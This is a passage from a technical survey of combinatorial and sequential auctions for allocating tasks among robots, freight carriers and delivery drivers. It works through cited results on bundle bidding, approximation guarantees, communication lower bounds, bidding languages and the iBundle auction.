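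The robots send the coordinator only their total cost for each bundle, not their positions or cost models. The coordinator gives each robot at most one bundle and may leave tasks for later. It maximizes rewards minus costs, where the first task in a bundle earns 300 and each further task earns 70 percent of the one before. The falling rewards keep a robot from collecting tasks that another could reach more easily. The ninth task adds only 17 to the reward, while on a map of 320 × 320 cells with fifty random tasks, the nearest other task is typically about 23 steps away even without obstacles. Bundles of nine are therefore rarely worthwhile, and a deeper tree would add little.

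Dahlquist and colleagues tested the method with four robots and fifty tasks on three maps resembling a forest, a cave system and a set of tunnels. They ran each scenario 100 times and repeated the auction every five time steps. In the baseline, each robot bid separately on each of its six nearest tasks. Bundling improved the time needed to finish all the tasks by about 14 to 18 percent, with similar computing time. In a second test, tasks appeared at random during the mission, with a 10 percent chance at each step, and the mission ended without warning after 600 steps. The robots that bid on bundles completed about 10 to 17 percent more tasks.

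These gains are for bidding on bundles instead of nearby single tasks. The tests don't measure how much the two-stage selection loses, because they include neither an optimal plan nor an auction with every pair.

The loss is likely to be greatest in tunnels, where two points can be close in a straight line but far apart by any route a robot can take. Suppose a robot has six tasks within 20 meters on the other side of a rock wall, each 300 meters away by tunnel, and a seventh task 25 meters ahead in its own tunnel. The first level of the tree takes the six behind the wall. The second stage then accounts for the long routes to them, but it cannot bring back the seventh task because that task never entered the tree. Dahlquist and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for speed, and argue that keeping several branches at each level makes it unlikely that all the good candidates are lost.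 Their separate tunnel inspection test, with two robots and fifty points along the walls, supports this only as an example, since the robots spread out to different parts of the tunnel but the test has no baseline.

A better estimate for the first stage need not take much computation. The coarse maps that Kishimoto and Sturtevant used for faster bidding keep the walls, so a search on such a map would rank the task in the robot's tunnel first. The paths between tasks also stay the same while the robot moves, so a robot could gradually replace the straight-line distances with path lengths it has already stored.

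### Filling a truck from a freight exchange

On a freight exchange, a carrier looks for loads that fit its route, and the number of possible bundles depends on thousands of open orders. The Dutch platform that Los and colleagues studied built three bundles of two orders and one bundle of three for each new order. A newer approach builds a whole truckload of work at once.

*Deep Learning-Accelerated Multi-Start Large Neighborhood Search for Real-time Freight Bundling* (Zhang, van Heeswijk and colleagues, 2025) describes the task for a single truck. The truck has a starting point, a destination, a capacity and a maximum route length, and each load has a pickup, a delivery and a payment. The platform looks for the set of loads, and the route through them, that earns the most. Because loads constantly appear and disappear, the platform freezes the market for a moment, solves the problem in a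 fraction of a second, then repeats this with the updated market.

The usual method for such problems is large neighborhood search, which starts from a workable route, replaces a few loads with others, and keeps the result if it is better. After many repetitions the route is usually good, but when the search has less than a second, much depends on the starting route. A simple rule such as "always add the load that pays best" can start the search with a load that takes the truck far from all the others, and swapping one or two of the other loads will not fix that.

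Zhang and colleagues use a neural network to build the starting routes. It adds one stop at a time, and the program blocks choices that would overload the truck, exceed the route length limit or deliver a load before picking it up. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, building many routes and adjusting toward those that earned more, so it needed no optimal routes to copy. The program starts its search from several of the network's routes. It also counts how often each load appears across these routes and uses the counts to choose which loads to remove during the search. It removes more loads at a time as the search goes on.

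On test problems, the total revenue was less than 2 percent below that of the best exact method. Without any search, the network's routes were better than those of established search methods that started from simple routes, and took less time. The full combination of network and search came closest to the optimum in most test settings, in about the same time as its competitors.

The 2 percent applies to one truck choosing from a fixed list of loads. It does not carry over to an auction among many trucks, because each load can go to only one of them. If ten trucks are near the same port, the best bundle for each may contain the same loads, and nine of them would get nothing. Zhang and colleagues list this conflict between carriers among the difficulties of the setting. A carrier's tenth-best bundle can be worth more to the auctioneer than a slightly better version of its first, because the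 auctioneer can fall back on it when the first conflicts with another carrier's bundle.

### Offers to drivers already on their way

In crowdsourced delivery, people take parcels along on trips they were going to make anyway. Çınar, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery*, note that several earlier models have drivers bid on bundles, so the operator selects from a limited set. In their own model, the operator offers each driver at most one bundle, with a payment, and the driver accepts or refuses all of it. A delivery company takes any remaining parcel at a known price.

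The main drawback for the driver is the detour, the extra distance compared with going straight to the destination. Çınar and colleagues give each offer a probability of acceptance that falls with the detour and the number of stops and rises with the payment to the driver, so they do not need a fixed limit on the detour. The operator then maximizes its expected saving, which is the probability of acceptance times the difference between the delivery company's price and the payment.

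Suppose a driver accepts an offer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the payment in euros minus the detour in kilometers minus the number of stops. The operator would otherwise pay a delivery company 6 euros per parcel, and two parcels are going to the same street, 3 kilometers out of the driver's way. The best payment for one parcel is 4 euros, which the driver accepts half the time, saving the operator 1 euro on average. The best payment for both parcels together is about 6.50 euros, which the driver accepts about 82 percent of the time, for an average saving of 4.50 euros. Offering the parcels separately to two such drivers would save 2 euros on average. But if the second parcel raised the detour to 11 kilometers, the best offer for the pair would save about 0.12 euros on average, and the operator would do better to offer one parcel. A long detour thus rules out a bundle without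 any limit on bundle size.

The largest problems in Çınar and colleagues' experiments have 120 parcels and 60 drivers, which gives about 510 million combinations of a driver and a bundle of up to four parcels. They search all the bundles without listing them, using column generation. The operator starts with a few bundles and solves the linear program with only those. The solution gives each task a price, which is how much the total cost would change if that task no longer needed doing. The operator then looks for a new bundle that costs less than the combined prices of its tasks, adds it and solves the program again.

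In the line example, the search stops after adding one bundle. With only the lowest single bids, the prices are 4 for P, 5 for Q and 5 for R. A's bundle of all three costs 7, well below the prices' total of 14, so it joins the list. The total cost falls to 7, and one possible set of new prices is 7/3 for each city. Every bundle now costs at least as much as the sum of its cities' prices. The closest is the pair P and Q, which costs 5 against 4.67. As in the search for the winning bids, these prices rule out any plan below 7, so no missing bundle can improve on the current plan.

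Graph-Cut and the two-stage method cannot produce this proof, because they stop when their list is complete and never test the bundles they left out. In harder cases, the solver still has to branch to reach a plan of whole bundles. Finding a better bundle is also difficult. For parcels, it is a routing problem in which the acceptance probability multiplies the saving, so costs no longer add up along the route. Çınar and colleagues therefore had to develop new rules for discarding partial routes. With these rules, their exact algorithms solved large problems in reasonable time, and faster heuristic versions gave high-quality solutions. Choosing bundles, drivers and payments together worked much better than choosing them one after the other.

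The method works only if the operator can calculate the cost of any bundle. Çınar and colleagues assume that the operator can estimate every driver's probability of accepting any offer. In an auction, the agents keep their costs private, so the auctioneer would have to announce prices and let each agent search for a bundle it can complete for less.

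## Selling tasks in successive rounds

Selling tasks a few at a time spares agents from pricing thousands of bundles, even when the auctioneer can't calculate their costs. An agent that has won some tasks only has to work out how much each remaining task would add to its costs. *Collaborative vehicle routing* (2017), a survey of how haulage companies exchange orders, points out that bidders in a multi-round auction never face the full complexity of the order pool. Putting fewer orders into the auction would also simplify it, but would make good solutions less likely.

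### One task per round

In each round of a sequential single-item auction, every agent bids its marginal cost for every unsold task, and the lowest bid wins. For the three cities on the line, with A at 0 and B at 12, the auction runs as follows.

| Round | A's bids | B's bids | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P 4, Q 5, R 7 | P 8, Q 7, R 5 | P to A for 4 |
| 2 | Q 1, R 3 | Q 7, R 5 | Q to A for 1 |
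| 3 | R 2 | R 5 | R to A for 2 |

The total is 7, the lowest possible. The separate auctions gave R to B because A had to bid 7 for it. Here A's bid for R falls to 3 and then to 2 as A wins cities along the way. A also avoids the exposure problem, because each bid depends only on tasks A already holds. A haulage company might still misstate its costs in an early round to gain in a later one.

If the agents calculate their routes exactly, the winning bids add up to the distance they drive, so the auctioneer always makes the sale that raises the team's total the least. Successive rounds also work on the road with cities at 8, 9, 10 and 14 and agents A at 0 and B at 21, where a limit of two cities per bundle raised the total from 17 to 20. B wins the city at 14 for 7, then the cities at 10, 9 and 8 for 4, 1 and 1. The total is 13, which is optimal.

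An agent doesn't have to send all its bids, since only its lowest can win. Koenig and colleagues describe a version in which each agent sends only its lowest bid, and sends another only when someone wins the task it bid on. In the line example, A bids on P, then Q, then R, while B's first bid of 5 for R stands throughout. The auction takes four bids, compared with fourteen if both agents bid on every bundle.

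With five agents and twenty tasks, this version needs between 24 and 100 bids. Only the winner's costs change after a sale, so the agents calculate 290 marginal costs in total. They can estimate these costs by cheapest insertion. The auction doesn't need a central auctioneer, because each agent can listen to the bids and identify the lowest one itself.

### An early sale that goes wrong

Koenig and colleagues give a small example in which the auction misses the best plan. Robot 1 stands at 0 and robot 2 at 2, with target X at 1 and target Y at 3. The best plan sends robot 1 to X and robot 2 to Y, for a total of 2.

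In the first round, both robots bid 1 for X, and robot 2 also bids 1 for Y. Suppose the tie goes to robot 2's bid for X. Robot 2's shortest route through both targets has length 3, so it now bids the extra 2 for Y. Robot 1 bids 3 for Y, so robot 2 wins both targets and the total is 3. Robot 2 can also win both without a tie. If X is at 1.01, robot 2's bid of 0.99 for X is the lowest in the first round, and the total is 2.98 against an optimum of 2.01.

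The auction never takes back a sale, so the robots could correct the mistake only by exchanging tasks afterwards. Small changes in the layout can determine whether such a mistake occurs. In one of Koenig and colleagues' layouts, with two robots and four targets, the successive auction finds the best plan, with a total of 11, while separate auctions produce a total of 20. In a similar layout, the successive auction also produces a total of 20, although 15 is possible.

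### At most twice the optimum

Koenig and colleagues prove that when the goal is to minimize total distance, the successive auction produces routes whose total length is at most twice the optimum. The table lists this guarantee alongside those for the other two kinds of auction, with the number of bids each requires for five agents and twenty tasks.

| Auction | Bids | Worst total distance, relative to the optimum |
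|---|---|---|
| Separate auctions, one per task | 100 | No limit |
| Successive auction | At most 100 | Between 1.5 and 2 |
| Combinatorial auction with all bundles | 5,242,875 | 1 |

The lower figure for the successive auction comes from the example with X and Y, and the upper figure comes from the theorem. The true worst case lies between them.

Separate auctions do badly when a group of targets is far from all the robots. Suppose ten robots stand side by side, each 100 from its own target, and the targets are 1 apart in a row. Each robot makes the lowest bid for its own target, so the team drives 1,000, although one robot could visit all ten targets by driving 109. With n robots and n targets, the ratio between these two distances approaches n as the targets get farther away, so it has no upper limit that holds for every layout. In a successive auction, the first robot to win a target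 can add a neighboring target by driving about 1 more, and the total stays close to 109.

The proof of the factor of 2 compares the auction with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects a set of points. The proof treats the robots' starting points as already connected, so the tree only has to link every target to some robot. The routes in the best plan also link every target to a robot, so the tree is at most as long as those routes combined.

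In any round, let d be the shortest distance from an unsold target to a place that some robot already holds, either its starting point or a target it has won. That robot could detour from that place to the unsold target and back, which adds at most 2d to its route. Its bid for the target is therefore at most 2d, and so is the winning bid.

We still have to show that the distances d from all the rounds add up to no more than the length of the network. Each time the auctioneer sells a target, we add a free link between that target and the places the robots already hold. This closes a loop, which must contain an original link joining one of those places to a target that was unsold before the round. We delete that link, which is at least as long as that round's d. The network still reaches every target, and each sale removes a different original link. The distances d therefore add up to at most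 the network's length, and the winning bids to at most twice that. In the example with X and Y, the network has length 2, and the winning bids of 1 and 2 add up to 3, below the limit of 4.

*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) gives the full proof. The guarantee still holds if the robots calculate their bids by cheapest insertion, because the detour in the proof is an insertion.

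### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the robots know the terrain, that travel costs the same for every robot and in both directions, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It also assumes that a robot can take any number of targets. The proof relies on the robot nearest to an unsold target being able to add it at little extra travel cost, which a slow or full robot can't do.

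Suppose four robots stand at 0, 2, 6 and 8 on a line, with targets at 1, 3, 7 and 9, and each robot can take only one target. The best plan has a total distance of 4. If ties are broken badly, the robot at 2 wins the target at 1, and the robot at 8 wins the target at 7. The robot at 6 then wins the target at 3, which leaves the robot at 0 with the target at 9. The total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 14, or 3.5 times the optimum.

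Differences in ability cause a similar problem. *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Sequential Single-Item Auctions* (Koenig and Tovey, 2013) describes a team in which one agent can do two kinds of task and another can do only the first. If the versatile agent wins a task of the first kind because it is closer, nobody is free to do a task of the second kind when one arrives.

The guarantee also covers only total distance. On the line, the successive auction gives everything to A, so the last city is reached late. To shorten the makespan, agents can bid the length of their whole route including the new city. A then wins P with a bid of 4. In the next round, A's bid for Q and B's bid for R tie at 5. Whichever the auctioneer accepts first, A ends up with P and Q, and B with R. Lagoudakis and colleagues analyze bidding rules for several such goals.

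The known guarantees are much weaker for makespan, the length of the longest route, than for total distance. Kishimoto and Sturtevant note that if each robot bids the distance from the nearest place it holds, as in the FastBid method for large maps, the total distance is still at most twice the optimum. With n robots, however, the longest route is guaranteed only to be within 2n times the optimum, which is ten times for five robots.

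In practice, successive auctions usually do much better than the guarantee. Koenig and colleagues report that the total distances in their experiments were close to optimal and much shorter than with separate auctions. Koenig and Tovey describe an auction for targets whose rewards shrink over time, as in deliveries after a disaster. In seconds, it found plans about as good as those an integer program found with a 12-hour limit.

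### Choosing which task to sell first

The mistake was to sell X first, when both robots were equally suited to it. The choice of robot mattered more for Y, which robot 2 could reach for 1 and robot 1 only for 3. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) therefore has the auctioneer sell the task with the largest gap between its lowest and second-lowest bids. The gap is 0 for X and 2 for Y, so robot 2 wins Y first. Robot 2 would then need 2 more to reach X, while robot 1 needs only 1, so robot 1 wins X and the total is 2.

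This rule led to lower team costs than the standard auction in three of the four settings that Koenig, Zheng and colleagues tested. Its guarantee is worse, though. The team cost can be three times the optimum, and the proven upper limit is the optimum multiplied by twice the number of targets, or 40 times the optimum for twenty targets. The robots must also send bids for every unsold target in every round, because the auctioneer needs the second-lowest bid for each.

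Zheng, Koenig and Tovey (2006), in *Improving Sequential Single-Item Auctions*, study another remedy, in which robots simulate the rest of the auction before they bid. A robot's bid for a target is the team's total cost if that robot wins the target and the usual auction allocates the others. Robot 2 would bid 3 for X and 2 for Y, and robot 1 would bid 2 for X, so the bad first sale would not happen. But each bid requires a simulated auction, so five robots with twenty targets would have to run 5 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 1,050 simulations.

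### Selling several tasks per round

The auctioneer can also avoid the mistake by selling X and Y in the same round, since the lowest-cost way to allocate both is the optimal plan. *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2007) develops this idea. In each round, the auctioneer sells k tasks to one or more agents, choosing the allocation that raises the team's cost the least. Agents may bid on bundles of up to k unsold tasks, and each can win one bundle per round. This is the ordinary successive auction when k = 1 and a full combinatorial auction when k is the total number of tasks.

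When two cities on the line are sold per round, A wins P and Q for 5 in the first round and R for 2 in the second, a total of 7. In a single round with at most two cities per bid, the agents drove 10. The two-city limit adds less driving here because A's second bid takes into account the cities it won in the first round.

An agent needs to send only a few bids per round, however many tasks there are. Suppose each round sells two tasks (k = 2). If one agent wins both, the winning bid must be the lowest bid on any pair, so each agent needs to send only its lowest bid on a pair. If two agents win one task each, an agent needs to send only its two lowest bids on single tasks, because the other winner can take only one of those tasks. Each agent therefore sends three bids.

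The same reasoning works for larger k. If an agent wins s tasks in a round, the others win at most k − s. The agent starts with its cheapest bundle of s tasks. For each task in that bundle, it adds the cheapest bundle of s tasks without that task, in case another agent wins it. It repeats this for the new bundles until it has allowed for k − s blocked tasks. This gives at most 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k − s) bids of size s. Adding these up over all sizes gives the following numbers for twenty unsold tasks.

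| Tasks sold per round | Bids each agent sends | Possible bundles of up to that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 210 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,195 |
| 5 | 39 | 21,699 |
| 6 | 105 | 60,459 |

The middle column would be the same for a thousand tasks. Koenig and Tovey report the same numbers of bids for two, three and six tasks per round. The agent still has to find its lowest bids, which may mean calculating bids for many bundles that it never sends. It can skip a bundle if the bid for part of it is already too high, because adding a task never makes a route shorter. The method therefore reduces communication and the auctioneer's work much more than the agents' work.

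The auctioneer can find the winners in a time that grows only in proportion to the number of bids. With k = 2, it first finds the lowest bid on a single task, say from agent r for task t. If two agents are to win one task each, there are only two cases to check:

- The lowest bid wins, along with the cheapest bid by another agent for another task.
- The lowest bid loses. Agent r then wins its other task, and another agent wins t. In any other combination, the lowest bid could replace one of the winning bids and reduce the total.

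The auctioneer compares the cheaper of these with the lowest bid on a pair. In the example with X and Y, suppose it starts from robot 2's bid of 1 for X. In the first case, robot 1 would have to take Y for 3, for a total of 4. In the second, robot 2 takes Y for 1 and robot 1 takes X for 1, for a total of 2. The second case wins because the lowest bid on the pair is 3.

A larger k means more cases to check, but their number doesn't depend on the number of agents or tasks. *Fast Winner Determination for Agent Coordination with SBB Auctions* (Daniel and Koenig, 2009) introduced an algorithm called Shrewd for this step. Its running time also grows in proportion to the number of bids, but it is typically much faster than the earlier method, so the auctioneer can sell more tasks per round.

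Koenig, Tovey and colleagues tested the bundle auctions on routing problems in which agents had limited capacity, and found that bundles could substantially reduce the team's cost. Capacity limits make an early mistake worse. If each robot in the example could take only one target, robot 2 would be full after winning X, and robot 1 would have to travel 3 to reach Y. The total would be 4, while selling both targets in one round would still give 2.

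### Building bundles without an auctioneer

In a successive auction, every robot needs to hear each round's winning bid before the next round starts, which is slow when messages pass from neighbor to neighbor. In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, Choi, Brunet and How (2009) propose the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which each robot plans several tasks ahead and resolves conflicts later.

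Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. It then builds a bundle by repeatedly adding the task that raises its score the most, as long as its bid beats the one on the list. When its bundle is full, or no other task is worth adding, it exchanges lists with its neighbors. If another agent has outbid it on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would have the lost task. It then adds tasks to its bundle again and exchanges lists, repeating until nothing changes.

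Suppose a city on the line is worth 20 minus the time at which an agent arrives. A adds P, Q and R to its bundle, with bids of 16, 15 and 13. B adds R, Q and P, with bids of 15, 13 and 12. After they exchange lists, A drops R, and B drops Q and P. Neither can outbid the other for the cities it has lost, so A visits P and Q, and B visits R.

Choi and colleagues prove that the agents reach an allocation without conflicts if the scores meet certain conditions, mainly that a task never becomes more valuable to an agent as its bundle grows. The driving distances on the line break this condition. If the agents bid marginal distances and the lowest bid wins, A adds P for 4, Q for 1 and R for 2, while B adds R for 5, Q for 2 and P for 1. B has the lower bid for P, and A has the lower bids for Q and R. But A's bids for Q and R depend on it also having P, and B's bid for P depends on it having Q and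 R. Each agent has lost the first city in its bundle, so both have to drop everything and start again.

When the condition holds and the agents agree on the facts, CBBA reaches the same allocation as an auction that sells one task at a time to the highest bidder. Its total score is at least half of the best possible, but can be close to half. Suppose each agent can take only one task. The first agent values task X at 10 and task Y at 9, and the second values X at 9 and Y at nothing. The first agent wins X, for a total of 10, while giving it Y and the second agent X would total 18.

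Choi and colleagues also report that the agents reach a conflict-free allocation even if they have different information about their surroundings or the communication network changes.

### How far ahead to plan

The maximum number of tasks in a robot's bundle is adjustable. A robot with a limit of one can choose a new task each time it finishes one, so this limit, unlike a size limit on bids, doesn't restrict how many tasks a robot does over a whole mission. In September 2026, Lott and Honary tested different limits in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*. Four identical robots started along one edge of an obstacle-free grid of 19 × 19 cells and had to visit ten targets.

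Lott and Honary compared three methods for allocating the targets. ACBBA is a version of CBBA in which the robots don't have to exchange messages in step. In PI (performance impact), the robots compare how much each task adds to the cost of the route it is on. In HIPC (hybrid information and plan consensus), each robot works out a plan for the whole team, keeps its own part and then checks it against the others' plans. They ran each method on the same 300 layouts with limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 tasks.

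The table shows the effect of raising the limit from 1 to 12, which is effectively no limit because there are only ten targets. Total effort is the number of steps all the robots take together. The last column gives the Gini coefficient for the number of tasks each robot completed, which is 0 if all four complete the same number and 0.75 if one completes them all.

| Method | Total effort | Makespan | Inequality of tasks |
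|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | −19.0% | +45.6% | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| PI | −23.0% | +94.3% | 0.21 to 0.58 |
| HIPC | −31.8% | +67.6% | 0.23 to 0.56 |

With ACBBA, for example, total effort fell from 80.9 to 65.6 steps, while the makespan rose from 23.4 to 34.1. A robot with a long bundle can plan one efficient route through many targets, which leaves less for the others to do. Total effort and makespan also conflict when robots plan more than one task at a time. Compared with a limit of two tasks, the limit that minimized total effort lengthened the makespan by 43 to 75 percent.

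Lott and Honary then repeated the runs, giving each message a 25 percent chance of not reaching a given robot. Lost messages did more harm when bundles were long. The loss raised ACBBA's total effort by 19.7 percent with a limit of one task per bundle and by 64.7 percent with a limit of 12. This brought total effort to about 97 steps with single tasks and 108 with the longest bundles, reversing the earlier ranking. For PI, the increases were 32.7 and 78.1 percent. Lott and Honary suggest that robots with long bundles keep tasks that others have already taken because the correcting messages never arrived.

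With lost messages, ACBBA and PI needed the least total effort at a bundle limit of two. Keeping the limit of 12 that was best on a perfect network raised total effort by 14.4 percent for ACBBA and 7.2 percent for PI, and raised the makespan by 30.0 and 41.8 percent respectively. The best limit hardly depended on which layouts were used to choose it. When Lott and Honary chose the limit on 270 layouts and tested it on the other 30, they got the same best limits in 498 of 500 repetitions for ACBBA and in all 500 for PI. Smaller tests with five and twenty targets showed the same shift toward short bundles.

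Even when messages were lost, HIPC did best with long bundles, and its total effort was almost the same at limits of 8 and 12. Its robots work out part of the team's plan themselves, which may make them less dependent on any single message. With ten targets, a bundle limit of one gave all three methods their shortest makespan, whether or not messages were lost. The tests covered only one rate of loss, and each message was lost independently of the others. A radio link that fails for minutes at a time could affect the robots differently.

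## Asking about only some bundles

A size limit or a list of selected bundles fixes in advance which prices the agents send. The auctioneer can instead ask for one price at a time and use each answer to choose the next question. For the three cities on the line, agents A and B have fourteen prices between them, and five are enough to find the cheapest plan and prove that it is the cheapest.

The auctioneer first asks A for its price for all three cities, which is 7. It then asks B for its prices for Q alone (7) and P alone (8). An extra city never shortens a route, so every plan that gives B either P or Q costs at least 7. In the only remaining plan, A takes P and Q and B takes R. The auctioneer asks for those two prices, finds that the plan costs 5 + 5 = 10, and can stop without learning the other nine prices.

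### A lower limit on communication

When there are many tasks, no way of asking questions can keep communication short in every case. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, consider two bidders and m items, where a bundle may have any value as long as adding items never lowers it. They prove that any method that always finds the efficient allocation must communicate at least as much as one bidder's complete price list, which has 2^m − 1 numbers. This holds even if the bidders are honest and can respond to each other's messages. It also holds for someone who already knows the best allocation and only has to convince the others. Any such proof must reveal bundle prices at which each bidder likes its own share best and the seller could not earn more from another allocation.

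The argument starts by pairing a bidder whose values are v with a mirror bidder. If M is the set of all items, the mirror bidder values a bundle S at v(M) − v(M without S), which is what the first bidder would lose by giving up S if it held every item. Every way of splitting all the items between the two therefore has the same total value, v(M).

Now take a different list of values, w, with its own mirror image, and suppose that both pairs have the same conversation. Each bidder reacts only to its own values and the messages so far, so the conversation would also be the same if the bidder with values v met the mirror image of w, or the bidder with values w met the mirror image of v. It would end with the same split, which gives some bundle T to the first bidder, and T has to be the best choice in both mixed pairs.

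- With v and the mirror of w, the total is w(M) + v(T) − w(T), so T must make v(T) − w(T) as large as possible.
- With w and the mirror of v, the total is v(M) + w(T) − v(T), so T must make v(T) − w(T) as small as possible.

Both can be true only if the difference is the same for every bundle. This difference is 0 for the empty bundle, so v and w are identical. Two different lists of values therefore never lead to the same conversation, so the messages must carry as much information as the whole list. The same reasoning works with costs instead of values.

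Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one does not help much. Selling all the items as a single lot to the higher of two bidders guarantees half of the best total, but guaranteeing more can be as hard as finding the best allocation. Suppose each bundle is worth either 0 or 1 to a bidder. Bundles with fewer than half the items are worth 0, bundles with more than half are worth 1, and those with exactly half can be worth either. The highest possible total for two bidders is 2, and the next highest is 1. A method that always achieves more than half of the best total must therefore find the best allocation every time, which takes at least one bit for each bundle of exactly half the items. With 40 items, that is about 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take a typist 164 years.

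With n bidders, selling all m items as a single lot to the highest bidder guarantees at least 1/n of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing a larger share takes communication that grows exponentially with m, as long as n is well below the square root of m.

### Where the limit does not apply

The proof works only if the mirror image is also a possible bidder, which is often not the case for driving costs. On the line, the mirror image of A would visit P and Q at a cost of 0, although they are a mile apart, and all three cities at a cost of 7. No truck has such costs. Where only distance matters, a truck can just send its position.

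Restricting the values bidders can have can also reduce the communication an auction needs. If raising the price of some items never makes a bidder lose interest in the others, one price per item is enough to support the best allocation. Nisan and Segal describe a way to find that allocation using communication that grows only as a fixed power of the number of items and bidders.

In the middle case, an item adds less value for a bidder the more items the bidder already has. Finding the exact optimum still takes exponential communication, but the auctioneer can get at least half of the best total value by selling the items one at a time, each to the bidder who gains the most from it. With five bidders and 40 items, the bidders report 200 numbers, one per bidder for each item. Driving costs often don't fit this case because a second city on the same road adds less cost than the first.

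The theorem also concerns the worst case. Nisan and Segal prove that expected communication is also exponential for some probability distributions of values, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic. They note that simulations up to that time had handled no more than about a dozen items.

### Short bids and long bids

The length of a bidder's message also depends on the bidding language, meaning the rules for combining bids. Suppose a carrier can haul any number of twenty unrelated loads for $100 each. Under OR, where any number of non-overlapping bids can win, it needs twenty bids. Under XOR, where at most one bid can win, it needs a separate bid for each of the 1,048,575 possible bundles. If the carrier has room for only one load, twenty XOR bids describe its costs exactly, which no set of plain OR bids can do.

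Combining the two rules can shorten the message further. Suppose ten of the loads are in the north and ten in the south, and the carrier's only driver can work in just one region. Pure XOR takes 1,023 bids for each region, or 2,046 in total. If the language allows an XOR between two OR lists, the carrier needs only twenty prices, ten in each list.

Dummy items give the same result in an auction that accepts only OR bids. The carrier invents one dummy item for each pair of a northern and a southern load and adds it to the bids on both. Every northern bid then overlaps every southern bid, but no two northern bids overlap. This takes 20 bids and 100 dummy items.

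A bidding language can also let bidders state lower and upper bounds instead of exact values. *ICE*, by Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, describes an exchange that works this way, with bids in the form of trees. The exchange can settle on an efficient trade before the bidders have worked out their exact values. Even so, no language can be short for every bidder. With 40 items, there are about 138 billion bundles of exactly 20 items. If a bidder values each of these at either zero or one, there are 2 to the power of 138 billion possible lists of values, and most of them take about 138 billion bits to write down in any language.

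An auction with several rounds can use a less expressive bidding language. Parkes points out that OR bids on single items cannot express most preferences in a one-shot auction, but they can in an ascending auction that lets bidders withdraw earlier bids. Bidders only have to state what they want at the current prices, rather than describe all their preferences at once.

### Asking for a price or for a choice

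The five questions at the start of this section were value queries, in which the auctioneer asks what one particular bundle is worth or costs. In a demand query, the auctioneer instead announces prices and asks the agent which bundle it would choose. The auctioneer needs demand queries for column generation when costs are private.

In the line example, the auctioneer can offer the lowest single bids as payments, and A then names all three cities, which is the bundle in the cheapest plan. With more tasks, this can save far more questions. Suppose each of twenty loads costs a carrier 1 to haul, except that one set of ten forms a closed loop and costs 9.5 instead of 10. There are 184,756 bundles of ten loads, and a value query on the wrong one doesn't help locate the loop, so the auctioneer might need 184,755 questions to identify it. But if the auctioneer offers a payment of 1 per load and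 asks for the carrier's choice, only the loop makes a profit, and the carrier names it immediately.

Demand queries move the search to the agent. To answer one, a truck has to choose its best set of cities and the shortest route through them, which is at least as hard as finding the shortest route through a given set. Demand queries are also subject to the limit on communication. With 40 items, an answer that names one of the 2^40 bundles carries 40 bits, so two bidders would need at least 3.4 billion answers in the worst case to guarantee more than half of the best total.

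### A run of iBundle

*iBundle* (Parkes, 1999) is an ascending auction that works through demand queries. All prices start at zero, and in each round bidders place XOR bids on the bundles that would give them the most profit. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest revenue, and the bidders who placed them become provisional winners. If a losing bidder has bid on a bundle, the bundle's price rises to that bid plus a fixed increment, unless it is already that high. Provisional winners must repeat their winning bids but may do so at the old price. The auction stops when every bidder still competing has won a bundle.

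To run it on the line example, suppose each city pays a fare of 4 to whoever visits it, and the auctioneer sells the right to serve the cities. A bundle is then worth its fares minus the driving. The three cities together are worth 5 to A and 4 to B. A also values P and Q together at 3, and each of the other two pairs at 1. The only other bundle worth anything to B is Q and R, at 1. The increment is 1. The first tie goes to B, and later ties go to the provisional winner.

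| Round | A's bids | B's bids | Provisional winner | New prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PQR 0 | PQR 0 | B | PQR 1 |
| 2 | PQR 1 | PQR 0 | A | – |
| 3 | PQR 1 | PQR 1 | A | PQR 2 |
| 4 | PQR 1 | PQR 2 | B | – |
| 5 | PQR 2, PQ 0 | PQR 2 | B | PQR 3, PQ 1 |
| 6 | PQR 3, PQ 1 | PQR 2 | A | – |
| 7 | PQR 3, PQ 1 | PQR 3, QR 0 | A | PQR 4, QR 1 |
| 8 | PQR 3, PQ 1 | none | A | – |

In round 5, the bundle of all three cities costs 2 and would leave A a profit of 3. The bundle of P and Q would leave A the same profit at a price of 0, so A bids on both. By round 8, no bundle would leave B any profit, so B stops bidding. A gets all three cities for 3, which is the efficient allocation.

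The auctioneer received bids on only four of the fourteen bidder-bundle pairs. It never asked about single cities, because neither bidder wanted one at these prices. A bidder also doesn't need an exact value for every bundle, as long as it knows which ones cannot be its best choice. The saving depends on bidders keeping the same few favorites. If each price increase makes them switch to a new bundle, the auction may have to price every bundle, which the theorem shows is sometimes unavoidable.

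According to Parkes, with n bidders and m items, the result falls short of the best total by at most three times the increment times the smaller of n and m. This bound is 6 in the example, more than the 5 that the best allocation is worth, so it did not guarantee the good result. An increment of 0.01 would reduce the bound to 0.06, but the price of the full set would still have to rise to about 4, which would take hundreds of rounds.

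The bound assumes that bidders bid on their most profitable bundles. When everyone faces the same prices, it also requires each bidder's losing bids to overlap one another. Suppose a bidder loses with bids of $100 for items 1, 2 and 3 and $50 for items 4 and 5. Both prices rise, even though the bidder wants only one of the bundles. A version with separate prices for each bidder removes this condition. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) extends the auction so that it ends with VCG payments. With these payments, a bidder has no reason to bid differently if the others bid on their most profitable bundles.

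### Bidding for track time

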